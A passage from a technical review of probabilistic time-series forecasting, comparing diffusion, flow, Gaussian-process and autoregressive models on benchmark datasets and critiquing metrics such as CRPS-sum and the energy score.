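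| CRPS | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSFlow | 0.191 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.074 | 0.230 |
| Small network, original coordinates | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.089 |
| MercerFlow | 0.188 | 0.133 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.087 |

MercerFlow used 1.5 GB of memory in training, compared with 7.1 GB for TSFlow, and took about a quarter of the time per epoch. But the special coordinates account for little of the gain in accuracy, since the same small network does almost as well without them. The TSFlow baseline was also weak, with a score on Traffic that varied by ±0.09 between runs and was worse than the 0.108 of DLinear, a linear model that gives only point forecasts. At a horizon of 720 steps on Electricity, cosine waves, which need no kernel, did slightly better than MercerFlow, with a CRPS of 0.043 compared with 0.046.

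The choice of kernel had a larger effect. Unlike TSFlow, MercerFlow sets the length scale separately for each dataset, using the likelihood of validation data. For Traffic, this likelihood was higher with a weekly periodic kernel than with the OU kernel used in the main tests, and switching to the periodic kernel lowered CRPS from 0.0875 to 0.0821. Adding independent noise with variance 1 to the kernel raised CRPS from 0.188 to 0.255 on ETTh1 but had almost no effect on ETTh2. The length scale mattered less. On artificial OU series, making it ten times too long raised CRPS by only 1%.

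A kernel can have a high likelihood and still give a poor long forecast. The OU kernel fitted ETTh1 better than it fitted the other four datasets, but the squared error of its mean forecast was 1.44 on standardized data, the second largest of the five. With a length scale of 336 hours, it predicts the next hour well, but its forecast then stays close to the last observed value and misses the daily cycle, which the flow has to add.

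### A starting point, not a posterior

If the kernel is right, a Gaussian process by itself gives the exact predictive distribution, and passing its draws through a flow can make them worse. In the AR(1) example, the exponential kernel already gives the correct forecast, so the best flow would leave each draw unchanged. But TSFlow and MercerFlow pair each real future with an unrelated draw from the Gaussian process. The average velocity therefore points towards the mean at first, and the spread shrinks to 71% of its correct value halfway through before growing back. With a perfect network, the first future value has the following spread.

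| Euler steps | Standard deviation, white-noise start | Standard deviation, exact Gaussian-process start | Outcomes inside the "90%" interval, Gaussian-process start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 87% |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 89% |
| Exact | 0.60 | 0.60 | 90% |

Even a perfect start does little to correct the error from taking too few steps. Kuleshov and colleagues report that 4 to 10 steps are enough for MercerFlow, because its CRPS on ETTh1 was 0.200 with 4 steps and 0.199 with 10 or 20. But in this example, taking only 4 steps raises the expected CRPS by just 2% even though coverage is poor, so a stable CRPS doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough.

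The flow can correct a wrong kernel and produce skewed or two-peaked forecasts, which a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise cannot, but the final distribution no longer has a simple formula for its mean, covariance or density. A Gaussian process may start with a wide spread when the context gives little information about the future, but the flow's training doesn't guarantee that the spread stays wide for unfamiliar contexts. Updating the forecast is also harder. If the first future value is 1.8, the Gaussian process immediately gives the second a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while TSFlow has to draw new starting points and solve the ODE again for every sample path.

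## Which forecasters score best on single time series?

No forecaster scores best on all eight of the datasets most often used to compare forecasts of single series. In the published scores below, TSFlow has the lowest CRPS on three datasets, a newer diffusion model called Control-TS on three, and TFT on one. Control-TS and a Gaussian process tie for the lowest on the eighth. When DeepAR and the diffusion model TSDiff have the same number of parameters, each scores better than the other on four of the datasets.

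The datasets come from GluonTS, an open-source forecasting library that also fixes the split between training and test data.

| Dataset | Measurements | Series | Horizon | Test forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hourly consumption of individual customers | 370 | 24 hours | 2,590 |
| Exchange | Daily exchange rates | 8 | 30 days | 40 |
| KDDCup | Hourly air quality in Beijing and London | 270 | 48 hours | 270 |
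| M4-Hourly | Hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition | 414 | 48 hours | 414 |
| Solar | Hourly output of solar plants in Alabama | 137 | 24 hours | 959 |
| Traffic | Hourly occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 963 | 24 hours | 6,741 |
| UberTLC | Hourly Uber pickups in New York | 262 | 24 hours | 262 |
| Wikipedia | Daily views of individual pages | 2,000 | 30 days | 10,000 |

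The neural forecasters learn from all the series in a dataset but forecast each one separately. The score is the average CRPS relative to the scale of the data, so it measures the accuracy of only the marginal distributions.

### The scores and where they come from

Most of the scores come from three studies. Kollovieh and colleagues compare their model, TSFlow, with statistical, neural and diffusion forecasters. Tóth and colleagues test Gaussian processes. *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (Omari, Khoury and Schuster, 2026) introduces Control-TS, which steers TSDiff with another model's forecast. Some scores first appeared in the 2023 TSDiff paper by Kollovieh and colleagues.

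The table's second column names the study that ran each model and any later study that reused its scores. Tóth and colleagues say they reused scores. The other later studies appear to have done the same, because their scores and error bars are identical to those in the earlier studies.

| Model | Study | Electricity | Exchange | KDDCup | M4 | Solar | Traffic | UberTLC | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
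| ARIMA | TSFlow, copied for Control-TS | 0.344 | 0.008 | 0.514 | 0.031 | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.478 | 0.654 |
| ETS | TSFlow | 0.055 | 0.008 | 0.584 | 0.070 | 0.550 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.651 |
| DeepAR | TSDiff, copied by Tóth | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.414 | 0.052 | 0.389 | 0.099 | 0.161 | 0.231 |
| DeepAR | TSFlow, mostly copied for Control-TS | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.362 | 0.045 | 0.429 | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
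| WaveNet | TSFlow | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.305 | 0.055 | 0.360 | 0.099 | 0.180 | 0.207 |
| TFT | TSFlow | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.543 | 0.038 | 0.371 | 0.128 | 0.202 | 0.219 |
| SVGP | Tóth | 0.104 | 0.011 | 0.323 | 0.048 | 0.341 | – | 0.326 | – |
| Deep-kernel Gaussian process | Tóth | 0.207 | 0.014 | 0.318 | 0.047 | 0.780 | – | 0.279 | – |
| Signature Gaussian process | Tóth | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.035 | 0.366 | 0.160 | 0.347 | 0.295 |
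| CSDI | TSFlow, copied for Control-TS | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.309 | 0.043 | 0.360 | 0.152 | 0.213 | 0.318 |
| SSSD | TSFlow, copied for Control-TS | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.274 | 0.050 | 0.384 | 0.097 | 0.156 | 0.209 |
| TSDiff, quantile guidance | TSDiff, copied for TSFlow | 0.049 | 0.011 | 0.311 | 0.036 | 0.358 | 0.098 | 0.172 | 0.221 |
| TSFlow, OU start | TSFlow, copied for Control-TS | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.288 | 0.028 | 0.344 | 0.082 | 0.154 | 0.207 |
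| Control-TS | Control-TS | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.022 | 0.341 | 0.097 | 0.169 | 0.200 |

Scores from different studies are only roughly comparable. DeepAR's CRPS rose by 10% on Solar and fell by 13% on KDDCup between its two runs. Even the seasonal naive forecast, which involves no training or randomness, scores 0.011 on Exchange and 0.410 on Wikipedia, the two daily datasets, in the TSDiff paper, but 0.013 and 0.423 in the TSFlow paper. The setups must therefore differ, perhaps in the assumed season length.

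The Control-TS paper also gives a CRPS formula based on pairs of samples instead of nine quantiles. For a correct Gaussian forecast, this formula gives values about 9% lower. However, when Omari and colleagues reran TSDiff, its scores on most datasets were close to those from 2023, so the formula probably doesn't explain Control-TS's results.

### TSFlow against statistical and neural forecasters

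The two statistical methods in the table fit each series separately. ARIMA extends autoregression by modelling changes between values and using past forecast errors. ETS, or exponential smoothing, keeps running estimates of the level, trend and season, with more weight on recent values. WaveNet is an autoregressive convolutional network first developed for audio.

In their own comparison, Kollovieh and colleagues report that TSFlow was best or tied for best on six datasets. Its clearest lead was on Traffic, where its CRPS was 15% below that of SSSD, the next best model. On UberTLC, the two models differed by 0.002, which is less than the ±0.007 variation in SSSD's results over five training runs. SSSD was best on KDDCup, with a CRPS of 0.274, although TSFlow reached 0.278 with a periodic kernel.

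TSFlow tied with WaveNet on Wikipedia at 0.207, but this result is uncertain because TSFlow with the same OU start scored 0.227 in a separate experiment in the same paper, worse than DeepAR, TFT and TSDiff.

Simple methods did well on two datasets. On Exchange, ARIMA and ETS matched TSFlow at 0.008, and TFT scored 0.007. Because scores are rounded to three decimals, TFT's true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, and the test has only 40 forecasts of eight related series. On M4, ARIMA scored 0.031, ahead of CSDI, SSSD and TSDiff. TSFlow scored lower still, at 0.028, but its score varied by ±0.008 between runs.

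ARIMA's results on other datasets depend heavily on the software and settings. On Electricity, its CRPS was 0.344, five times the seasonal naive forecast's 0.069, so the automatic fit probably missed the daily cycle. On UberTLC, it scored 0.478 in the TSFlow paper but 0.284 in the TSDiff paper, which used different software.

Before TSFlow, diffusion models had no consistent lead over autoregressive networks. CSDI beat DeepAR on KDDCup, M4 and Solar, lost to it on Traffic, UberTLC and Wikipedia, and tied on the other two. TSDiff beat WaveNet on six of the eight datasets, but the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002 on Exchange, Solar and Traffic.

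The inputs can matter as much as the type of model. When Kollovieh and colleagues added lag features to TSFlow, its CRPS on Traffic improved from 0.107, slightly worse than DeepAR and WaveNet, to 0.084. On KDDCup, the same change worsened CRPS from 0.273 to 0.392, and the score recovered to 0.285 only when the network's layers also passed information backwards in time. Giving every model in a comparison the same lag features could therefore help one model and harm another.

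Tuning may also have been uneven. Kollovieh and colleagues tested TSFlow with four kinds of starting noise but ran most competitors only with their recommended settings. They did adapt SSSD, shrinking its network to about TSFlow's size to avoid overfitting. The extra choice doesn't explain TSFlow's lead, because TSFlow with OU starting noise alone is best or tied for best on the same six datasets.

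### Gaussian processes and the KDDCup discrepancy

In the comparison by Tóth and colleagues, SVGP was best on Solar with a CRPS of 0.341, ahead of TSDiff with 0.358 and DeepAR with 0.389. Their signature Gaussian process was best on M4 and KDDCup. The KDDCup result looks stronger because they list TSDiff's CRPS as 0.754, worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.561, whereas TSDiff scores about 0.31 in the other two studies.

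The discrepancy comes from mixing two versions of TSDiff from the 2023 paper by Kollovieh and colleagues. TSDiff-Q uses quantile guidance to add the context during sampling, while TSDiff-Cond receives the context during training. Tóth and colleagues' TSDiff row contains the TSDiff-Q score for Solar and the TSDiff-Cond scores for the other seven datasets.

| | Solar | KDDCup | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
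| TSDiff, as listed by Tóth and colleagues | 0.358 | 0.754 | 0.039 |
| TSDiff-Cond | 0.338 | 0.754 | 0.039 |
| TSDiff-Q | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.036 |
| Best Gaussian process | 0.341 | 0.291 | 0.035 |

If TSDiff-Cond is the diffusion model compared on every dataset, SVGP no longer leads on Solar. If TSDiff-Q is used instead, the Gaussian processes still lead on all three datasets, but their margin falls from 61% to 6% on KDDCup and from 10% to 3% on M4. The KDDCup lead is uncertain because the scores varied by ±0.026 for TSDiff-Q and ±0.015 for the signature model.

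SSSD, like TSDiff-Cond, receives the context during training, and the two have closely related networks. But SSSD scored 0.274 on KDDCup, where TSDiff-Cond failed, so that failure does not mean that diffusion models should be trained without the context.

The Gaussian processes also had an advantage because only their forecasts received the width correction after training. Tóth and colleagues say that this correction often improved the results, but they don't report scores without it. In the example from the first section, correcting a standard deviation that is a third of the true value or double it lowers the expected CRPS by 14%. An improvement of that size would be larger than the Gaussian processes' lead over TSDiff-Q on any of these datasets.

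The Gaussian processes did much worse on some other datasets. On UberTLC, both SVGP and the signature model were worse than the seasonal naive forecast, which scored 0.299. On Electricity, SVGP scored 0.104, also worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.069. The deep-kernel model's score varied by ±0.269 between runs on Solar, so its poor average there may partly reflect unstable training. All of these models assume Gaussian noise, which may be a poor fit for hourly pickup counts.

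The signature model usually trained faster than TSDiff. The table gives training times in hours.

| | Electricity | Exchange | KDDCup | M4 | Solar | Traffic | UberTLC | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 2.23 | 0.75 | 2.03 | 1.68 | 1.90 | – | 1.89 | – |
| Deep-kernel Gaussian process | 1.91 | 0.65 | 1.55 | 1.94 | 2.41 | – | 2.19 | – |
| Signature Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 2.70 | 0.71 | 6.10 |
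| TSDiff | 4.09 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 2.75 | 4.44 | 3.19 | 6.17 |

The signature model's advantage over TSDiff ranges from about seven times on Exchange to almost nothing on Wikipedia, which has many short series. It is largest on datasets with long series because the signature model processes a whole series at once. Tóth and colleagues capped the number of training steps for SVGP and the deep-kernel model to keep training times comparable, so those two models' times don't show how long full training would take.

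SVGP and the deep-kernel model have no results on Traffic and Wikipedia because forecasting would have taken more than 12 hours. These datasets have the most test forecasts, so a method that trains in two hours can still be too slow to use at this scale.

### Control-TS: steering diffusion with quantiles

Control-TS combines TSDiff with a forecaster that outputs explicit uncertainty estimates, either DeepAR or TFT. Omari and colleagues train the two models separately and freeze them, then train a third network, the controller, to turn the quantile forecasts from DeepAR or TFT into corrections for TSDiff's denoiser.

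1. DeepAR or TFT forecasts one, three or five quantiles for every future step. The set of three contains the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For DeepAR, these come from 100 sample paths.
2. The controller receives the observed context followed by these quantiles, with one channel for each quantile level.
3. TSDiff's denoiser has three main blocks of layers, and the controller has three matching ones. The output of each controller block passes through a small linear layer and adds to the input of the matching denoiser block.
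4. Training uses the ordinary noise-prediction loss and changes only the controller and its linear layers.
5. To forecast, the sampler runs TSDiff's usual 100 diffusion steps with these corrections, while observation self-guidance still pulls the generated past towards the observed values.

In symbols, denoiser block b computes

v_b = B_b(v_{b−1} + Z_b u_b, k), with u_b = C_b(u_{b−1}, k)

where B_b is the frozen block, C_b the controller block, Z_b the linear layer between them and k the diffusion step. Every Z_b starts at zero, so the combined model initially gives the same noise estimates as TSDiff and departs from them only as training finds useful corrections. Without this zero start, CRPS was higher on all eight datasets, and on Solar it rose from 0.341 to 0.433.

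Because the quantiles describe each future step separately, the diffusion model still has to learn from the data how the steps vary together.

Control-TS had a lower CRPS on every dataset than TSDiff, which Omari and colleagues ran again for this comparison.

| Dataset | TSDiff, new run | Control-TS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.049 | 0.047 | 4% |
| Exchange | 0.012 | 0.008 | 33% |
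| KDDCup | 0.312 | 0.249 | 20% |
| M4 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 35% |
| Solar | 0.402 | 0.341 | 15% |
| Traffic | 0.099 | 0.097 | 2% |
| UberTLC | 0.172 | 0.169 | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.211 | 0.200 | 5% |

Omari and colleagues chose the external forecaster and the number of quantiles separately for each dataset, using validation data. A fixed choice would not have improved every score. For example, using only the median gave a CRPS of 0.408 on Solar, slightly worse than TSDiff's 0.402.

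The gain on Solar also depends on which TSDiff result is the baseline. Control-TS scored 0.341, which is only 5% better than the 0.358 that TSDiff-Q scored in 2023 and slightly worse than the 0.338 that TSDiff-Cond had already scored.

The quantiles themselves seem to account for much of the improvement. When Omari and colleagues gave the same controller only repeated copies of the context, it did worse than with quantiles in 21 of 24 comparisons. On Electricity, however, the controller reached 0.047 with the context alone, the same as the best version with quantiles, so the improvement there may come just from the extra trained layers.

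The best way to add the quantiles also varied by dataset. Retraining the denoiser with the quantiles added to its input gave a CRPS of 0.308 on Solar, lower than any score in the main table, but made the forecasts worse on four other datasets. Mixing the forecasts of TSDiff and the external model was best on UberTLC, with a CRPS of 0.163. Of the methods tested, only Control-TS improved the forecasts on all eight datasets.

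Control-TS can lose its advantage over TSDiff if its quantiles are inaccurate. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the scaled quantiles made it worse than TSDiff on five datasets, though on KDDCup it remained much better even with twice as much noise. Control-TS also makes forecasting 17% to 61% slower, including the time to compute the quantiles.

Omari and colleagues average their results over three runs with different random seeds, but the variation looks surprisingly small. Their error bars for TSDiff are ±0.000 on Solar and ±0.001 on KDDCup, compared with ±0.020 and ±0.026 in the 2023 paper. The runs may all sample from one trained network. If so, the error bars leave out differences between training runs, which matter most when judging the gains of 2%.

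### Forecasters of equal size

Control-TS contains two forecasters and a controller, so it has more parameters than TSDiff alone. To check whether size explains its results, Omari and colleagues enlarged TSDiff, DeepAR and TFT to about 500,000 parameters each. Control-TS has 408,000 to 506,000 in total. The enlarged TSDiff and DeepAR also provide the fairest comparison here between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one.

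| CRPS | TSDiff-Wide | DeepAR-Large | TFT-Large | Control-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.048 | 0.047 ± 0.001 | 0.048 ± 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Exchange | 0.012 | 0.022 ± 0.006 | 0.010 ± 0.001 | 0.008 |
| KDDCup | 0.345 | 0.380 ± 0.019 | 0.354 ± 0.044 | 0.249 |
| M4 | 0.035 | 0.047 ± 0.006 | 0.030 ± 0.003 | 0.022 |
| Solar | 0.409 | 0.371 ± 0.020 | 0.552 ± 0.045 | 0.341 |
| Traffic | 0.095 | 0.092 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.010 | 0.097 |
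| UberTLC | 0.167 | 0.164 ± 0.005 | 0.161 ± 0.002 | 0.169 |
| Wikipedia | 0.222 | 0.227 ± 0.006 | 0.205 ± 0.001 | 0.200 |

DeepAR-Large beat TSDiff-Wide on Electricity, Solar, Traffic and UberTLC, and lost on the other four datasets. On Electricity, Traffic, UberTLC and Wikipedia, the gap was no larger than DeepAR's variation between training runs. DeepAR led by more than that on Solar, as did TSDiff on Exchange, KDDCup and M4, but with only three runs even these gaps are uncertain. DeepAR's lead on Solar also depends on Omari and colleagues' TSDiff results there, which are weak compared with the 0.358 that the smaller TSDiff-Q scored in 2023.

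TFT-Large, a direct forecaster, did better than TSDiff-Wide on four datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Ordinary diffusion therefore shows no general advantage in CRPS over either alternative at this size.

Comparing models of equal size is not necessarily fair, because adding parameters can make forecasts worse. Widening TSDiff improved its score on Electricity, Traffic and UberTLC but worsened its CRPS on KDDCup from 0.312 to 0.345. On Exchange, which has only eight series to learn from, DeepAR-Large did worse than the smaller DeepAR from the TSFlow study. But using the better size of each model on each dataset gives the same even split between DeepAR and TSDiff.

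Control-TS matched or beat all three enlarged models on six datasets, so its gains there don't come from size alone. On Traffic and UberTLC, both TSDiff-Wide and DeepAR-Large outperformed Control-TS.

TSFlow has only about 176,000 parameters, but its published scores are lower (better) than DeepAR-Large's on all eight datasets. The difference is 11% on Traffic and 6% on UberTLC, where ordinary TSDiff had no advantage. This is the best evidence in these studies for a generative model over an autoregressive one, though it combines results from two papers. Omari and colleagues also enlarged DeepAR to match a parameter budget, not to find its best settings.

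## Does the ranking hold for many series at once and for long horizons?

Diffusion models became known in forecasting for predicting hundreds of series at once. In 2021, Rasul and colleagues tested TimeGrad, which generates the values of all the series together at each time step. They used six datasets of 8 to 2,000 series, with horizons of 24 or 30 steps. Their main measure was CRPS-sum, the CRPS of the total over all series, and they presented TimeGrad as the new state of the art.

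The table gives CRPS-sum scores that *SimDiff* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports for models from before and after TimeGrad. MG-TSD is a diffusion model that works at several time resolutions, and SimDiff is the paper's own model.

| CRPS-sum | Electricity | Traffic | Taxi | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-copula | 0.024 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.086 |
| Recurrent network with a flow | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
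| TimeGrad | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.137 | 0.064 |
| CSDI | 0.029 | 0.053 | – | – |
| SSSD | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.133 | 0.065 |
| TSDiff | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| MG-TSD | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.063 |
| TMDM | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.172 | 0.060 |
| SimDiff | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.166 | 0.057 |

TimeGrad's score is 26% to 36% lower (better) than GP-copula's on Traffic, Taxi and Wikipedia, but slightly higher on Electricity. Its lead over the flow model is smaller, ranging from 28% on Traffic to 4% on Wikipedia. CSDI ran out of memory on the two largest datasets.

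SimDiff, in the last row, processes each series separately, starting from independent noise, so its sample paths contain no dependence between series beyond what the past explains. Surprisingly, it still has the lowest CRPS-sum on three of the four datasets. TSDiff, which also models one series at a time, comes second on Electricity. Either the series are almost independent once their past is known, or CRPS-sum is a poor test of dependence.

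### What the sum hides

Suppose two hospitals will admit 80 and 60 patients tomorrow, and a forecaster predicts 60 and 80 with certainty. Each forecast is wrong by 20, but the total of 140 is right, so the CRPS-sum is zero.

Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, found the same effect in real data. They built two dummy forecasters for the eight exchange rates. The first forecasts the average of all eight currencies' latest values for every currency, plus tiny random noise. The second forecasts each currency's own latest value, again with tiny noise.

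| Exchange | GP-copula | Same number for every currency | Each currency's latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS-sum | 0.0070 | 0.0049 | 0.0048 |
| Average CRPS | 0.0092 | 0.4425 | 0.0077 |
| Energy score | 0.0043 | 0.2037 | 0.0032 |

The first dummy beats GP-copula on CRPS-sum, although its average CRPS is 48 times as high. Eight copies of an average add up to the same total as the eight original values, so the dummy forecasts no change in the total, which is hard to improve on for exchange rates. The second dummy wins on all three scores, but this points to a problem with the dataset more than with the scores, because repeating the latest value is a good forecast of an exchange rate.

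Variation in the data can cancel too. If one series is always the negative of another, their total is always zero, and CRPS-sum doesn't measure how much either series varies.

### Energy and variogram scores

The energy score extends CRPS to several values at once by replacing the absolute difference with the distance between two vectors:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

X and X′ are independent draws of the whole vector from the forecast F, and y is the observed vector. The score is strictly proper, so only the correct joint distribution achieves the best average score. CRPS-sum is proper but not strictly proper, because many joint distributions give the same distribution of the total.

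The variogram score looks at differences between series. For every pair i and j, it compares the observed difference with the average difference in the forecast:

VS(F, y) = Σ (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²

The power p is often 0.5. The observed differences reveal whether two series tend to stay close together.

Koochali and colleagues tested how CRPS-sum and the energy score change when a forecast has the wrong correlation between two Gaussian series. The energy score was similarly sensitive to the error whether the true correlation was positive or negative. CRPS-sum changed strongly when the true correlation was negative and hardly at all when it was positive.

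In this example, two series each have variance 1, and the forecaster gets both marginal distributions right but treats the series as independent. The table shows how much higher each expected score is than the correct forecast's.

| Score | True correlation 0.8 | True correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average CRPS | 0% | 0% |
| CRPS-sum | 1.8% | 23% |
| Energy score | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Variogram score, p = 0.5 | 136% | 10% |

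The forecast standard deviation of the total is 1.41. The true value is 1.90 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, so the relative error is larger in the second case. Scoring the difference between the two series instead of their sum would swap the two CRPS-sum figures, so an evaluator who scores both the sum and the difference would notice the mistake in either case.

The energy score becomes less sensitive as the number of series grows, as Koochali and colleagues also point out. With 100 series made up of 50 such pairs, ignoring all the correlations raises the expected energy score by only 0.08%, a difference that random variation between test periods could easily hide. The variogram score depends only on differences between series, so a forecast that is 100 units too high for every series gets the same score as the same forecast at the right level. A variogram score is therefore informative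 only alongside a score for the marginal distributions.

### Have these comparisons measured joint dependence?

The CRPS-sum rankings could come entirely from better marginal forecasts. Suppose the forecast errors of any two of the 963 traffic sensors have a correlation of 0.1. If a model treats the sensors as independent, its standard deviation for their total is about a tenth of the correct value, but its expected CRPS-sum is only 32% higher than the correct forecast's. SimDiff's CRPS-sum on Traffic is half of GP-copula's, so a more accurate centre of the forecast distribution could outweigh badly wrong dependence between sensors. Ding and colleagues also report average CRPS, and SimDiff leads on the same three datasets as before, which fits this explanation.

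TimeGrad's lead over flows largely disappears when the metric is average CRPS. *ProbTS* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that runs point and probabilistic forecasters on the same data splits, tunes the main settings of every model and trains each model five times. The table shows its results for five of the six original datasets. PatchTST, a Transformer that divides the context into short patches, gives only a point forecast, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

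| Average CRPS, 24 or 30 steps | Exchange | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with Real NVP | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.055 | 0.161 | 0.282 |
| Recurrent network with masked flow | 0.015 | 0.386 | 0.051 | 0.131 | 0.281 |
| Transformer with masked flow | 0.011 | 0.400 | 0.054 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| TimeGrad | 0.011 | 0.359 | 0.052 | 0.164 | 0.272 |
| CSDI | 0.008 | 0.366 | 0.050 | 0.146 | 0.219 |
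| PatchTST (point forecast) | 0.010 | 0.496 | 0.067 | 0.202 | 0.257 |

TimeGrad scores better than all three flows on Solar and Wikipedia but worse than all three on Traffic, where its score varied by ±0.091 between runs. CSDI, which denoises the whole horizon together, is the more consistent diffusion model, with the lowest score on Exchange, Electricity and Wikipedia. PatchTST beats TimeGrad on Wikipedia even though CRPS puts its point forecasts at a considerable disadvantage. For Gaussian outcomes, a correct distribution has a CRPS 29% below the absolute error of its median, and a point forecast gets none of this reduction.

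These scores are on a different scale from those of Ding and colleagues, who report an average CRPS of 0.34 for TimeGrad on Electricity, compared with 0.052 here.

Neither study reports an energy or variogram score, so CRPS-sum is their only evidence on dependence between series. The only copula model they include is GP-copula, from 2019. TACTiS, a 2022 model that uses attention to learn how series depend on one another, would be a harder test for diffusion. In theory, diffusion can represent complicated joint distributions, but these comparisons don't show that it forecasts them better than a copula or a flow.

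An evaluator could test whether a joint score reflects dependence between series by shuffling each series separately across a model's sample paths. This preserves every marginal distribution but destroys the dependence between series. If the score barely changes, either the model learned little dependence or the score is insensitive to it.

### From one day to one month

Most of the comparisons so far cover forecasts of a day or two of hourly data. Zhang and colleagues also tested horizons from 96 to 720 steps (30 days for hourly data), giving every model a context of 96 steps. The table shows how average CRPS changed between the shortest and longest horizons.

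| CRPS, 96 → 720 steps | PatchTST (point forecast) | TimeGrad | Recurrent network with Real NVP | CSDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.328 → 0.397 | 0.455 → 0.523 | 0.379 → 0.502 | 0.437 → 0.528 |
| ETTh2 | 0.177 → 0.252 | 0.358 → 0.445 | 0.432 → 0.539 | 0.164 → 0.302 |
| ETTm1 | 0.272 → 0.353 | 0.522 → 0.621 | 0.383 → 0.546 | 0.236 → 0.448 |
| ETTm2 | 0.132 → 0.205 | 0.427 → 0.470 | 0.319 → 0.561 | 0.115 → 0.239 |
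| Electricity | 0.086 → 0.116 | 0.096 → 0.108 | 0.094 → 0.114 | 0.153 → – |
| Exchange | 0.023 → 0.072 | 0.068 → 0.099 | 0.071 → 0.079 | 0.028 → 0.143 |
| Traffic | 0.248 → 0.266 | 0.202 → 0.220 | 0.187 → 0.211 | – |
| Weather | 0.087 → 0.094 | 0.130 → 0.113 | 0.116 → 0.110 | 0.068 → 0.087 |

TimeGrad does far worse than PatchTST on six of the eight datasets at 96 steps, even though PatchTST gives no estimate of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up as TimeGrad feeds its own samples back in, especially in series with strong trends. The results only partly support this explanation. If errors kept building up, the gap to PatchTST should grow with the horizon, but most of it was already present at 96 steps, and between 96 and 720 steps it grew noticeably on only two datasets, ETTh2 and ETTm1. The explanation fits the recurrent flow better, since that model's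 gap to PatchTST grew on all four ETT datasets.

CSDI does not feed its predictions back into the model, but its forecasts deteriorated faster than TimeGrad's as the horizon lengthened. It beat PatchTST on four datasets at 96 steps but only on Weather at 720. On ETTm1, its CRPS rose by 90%, compared with 19% for TimeGrad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CSDI learns less efficiently as the horizon grows.

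CSDI's memory use is the more immediate obstacle. With a 96-step horizon and one window at a time, CSDI needed 9.1 GB on Traffic, compared with 0.33 GB for TimeGrad. It produced no Traffic results at any horizon and completed only the two shorter horizons on Electricity.

CSDI was also slower than TimeGrad, despite needing far fewer network evaluations. Forecasting 96 steps on Electricity took CSDI 388 seconds per sample and TimeGrad 14, because every CSDI evaluation applies attention across all time steps and series. TimeGrad was still much slower than models that don't use diffusion. For 720 steps on Traffic, it took 258 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a recurrent flow and about 0.01 seconds for PatchTST.

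### Strong seasons

On Traffic, the exception in the table, both step-by-step models beat PatchTST at every horizon. The Traffic data has strong daily patterns and little trend, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step generation is particularly good at capturing seasonality.

Part of this lead comes from comparing distributions with a point forecast. At 96 steps, TimeGrad's CRPS on Traffic is 19% below PatchTST's, but the absolute error of its point forecast is only 6% lower (0.234 against 0.248). At 720 steps, the difference in absolute error is about 1%.

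Artificial series give even weaker support. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the seasonality, TimeGrad's CRPS improved slightly, from 0.024 to 0.022, while PatchTST's stayed at 0.012. A strong trend widened the gap, as TimeGrad's CRPS worsened to 0.042 and PatchTST's improved to 0.001.

### Normalization changes the order

TimeGrad normally uses mean scaling, which divides each series by its average size over the context. This works poorly for a series that moves between 99 and 101, because the scaled values barely differ from 1. Reversible instance normalization (RevIN), the usual choice in long-horizon point forecasting, subtracts the context's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then reverses both operations on the forecast. It also includes a learned scale and shift.

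Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with each method. The table shows CRPS at 720 steps.

| Dataset | TimeGrad, mean scaling | TimeGrad, RevIN | CSDI, none | CSDI, RevIN | PatchTST, RevIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.867 | 0.344 | 0.561 | 0.396 | 0.391 |
| ETTh2 | 0.374 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.205 | 0.230 |
| ETTm1 | 0.583 | 0.336 | 0.393 | 0.379 | 0.347 |
| ETTm2 | 0.290 | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.189 | 0.206 |
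| Exchange | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Weather | 0.197 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.179 | 0.095 |
| Traffic | 0.218 | 0.266 | – | – | 0.257 |

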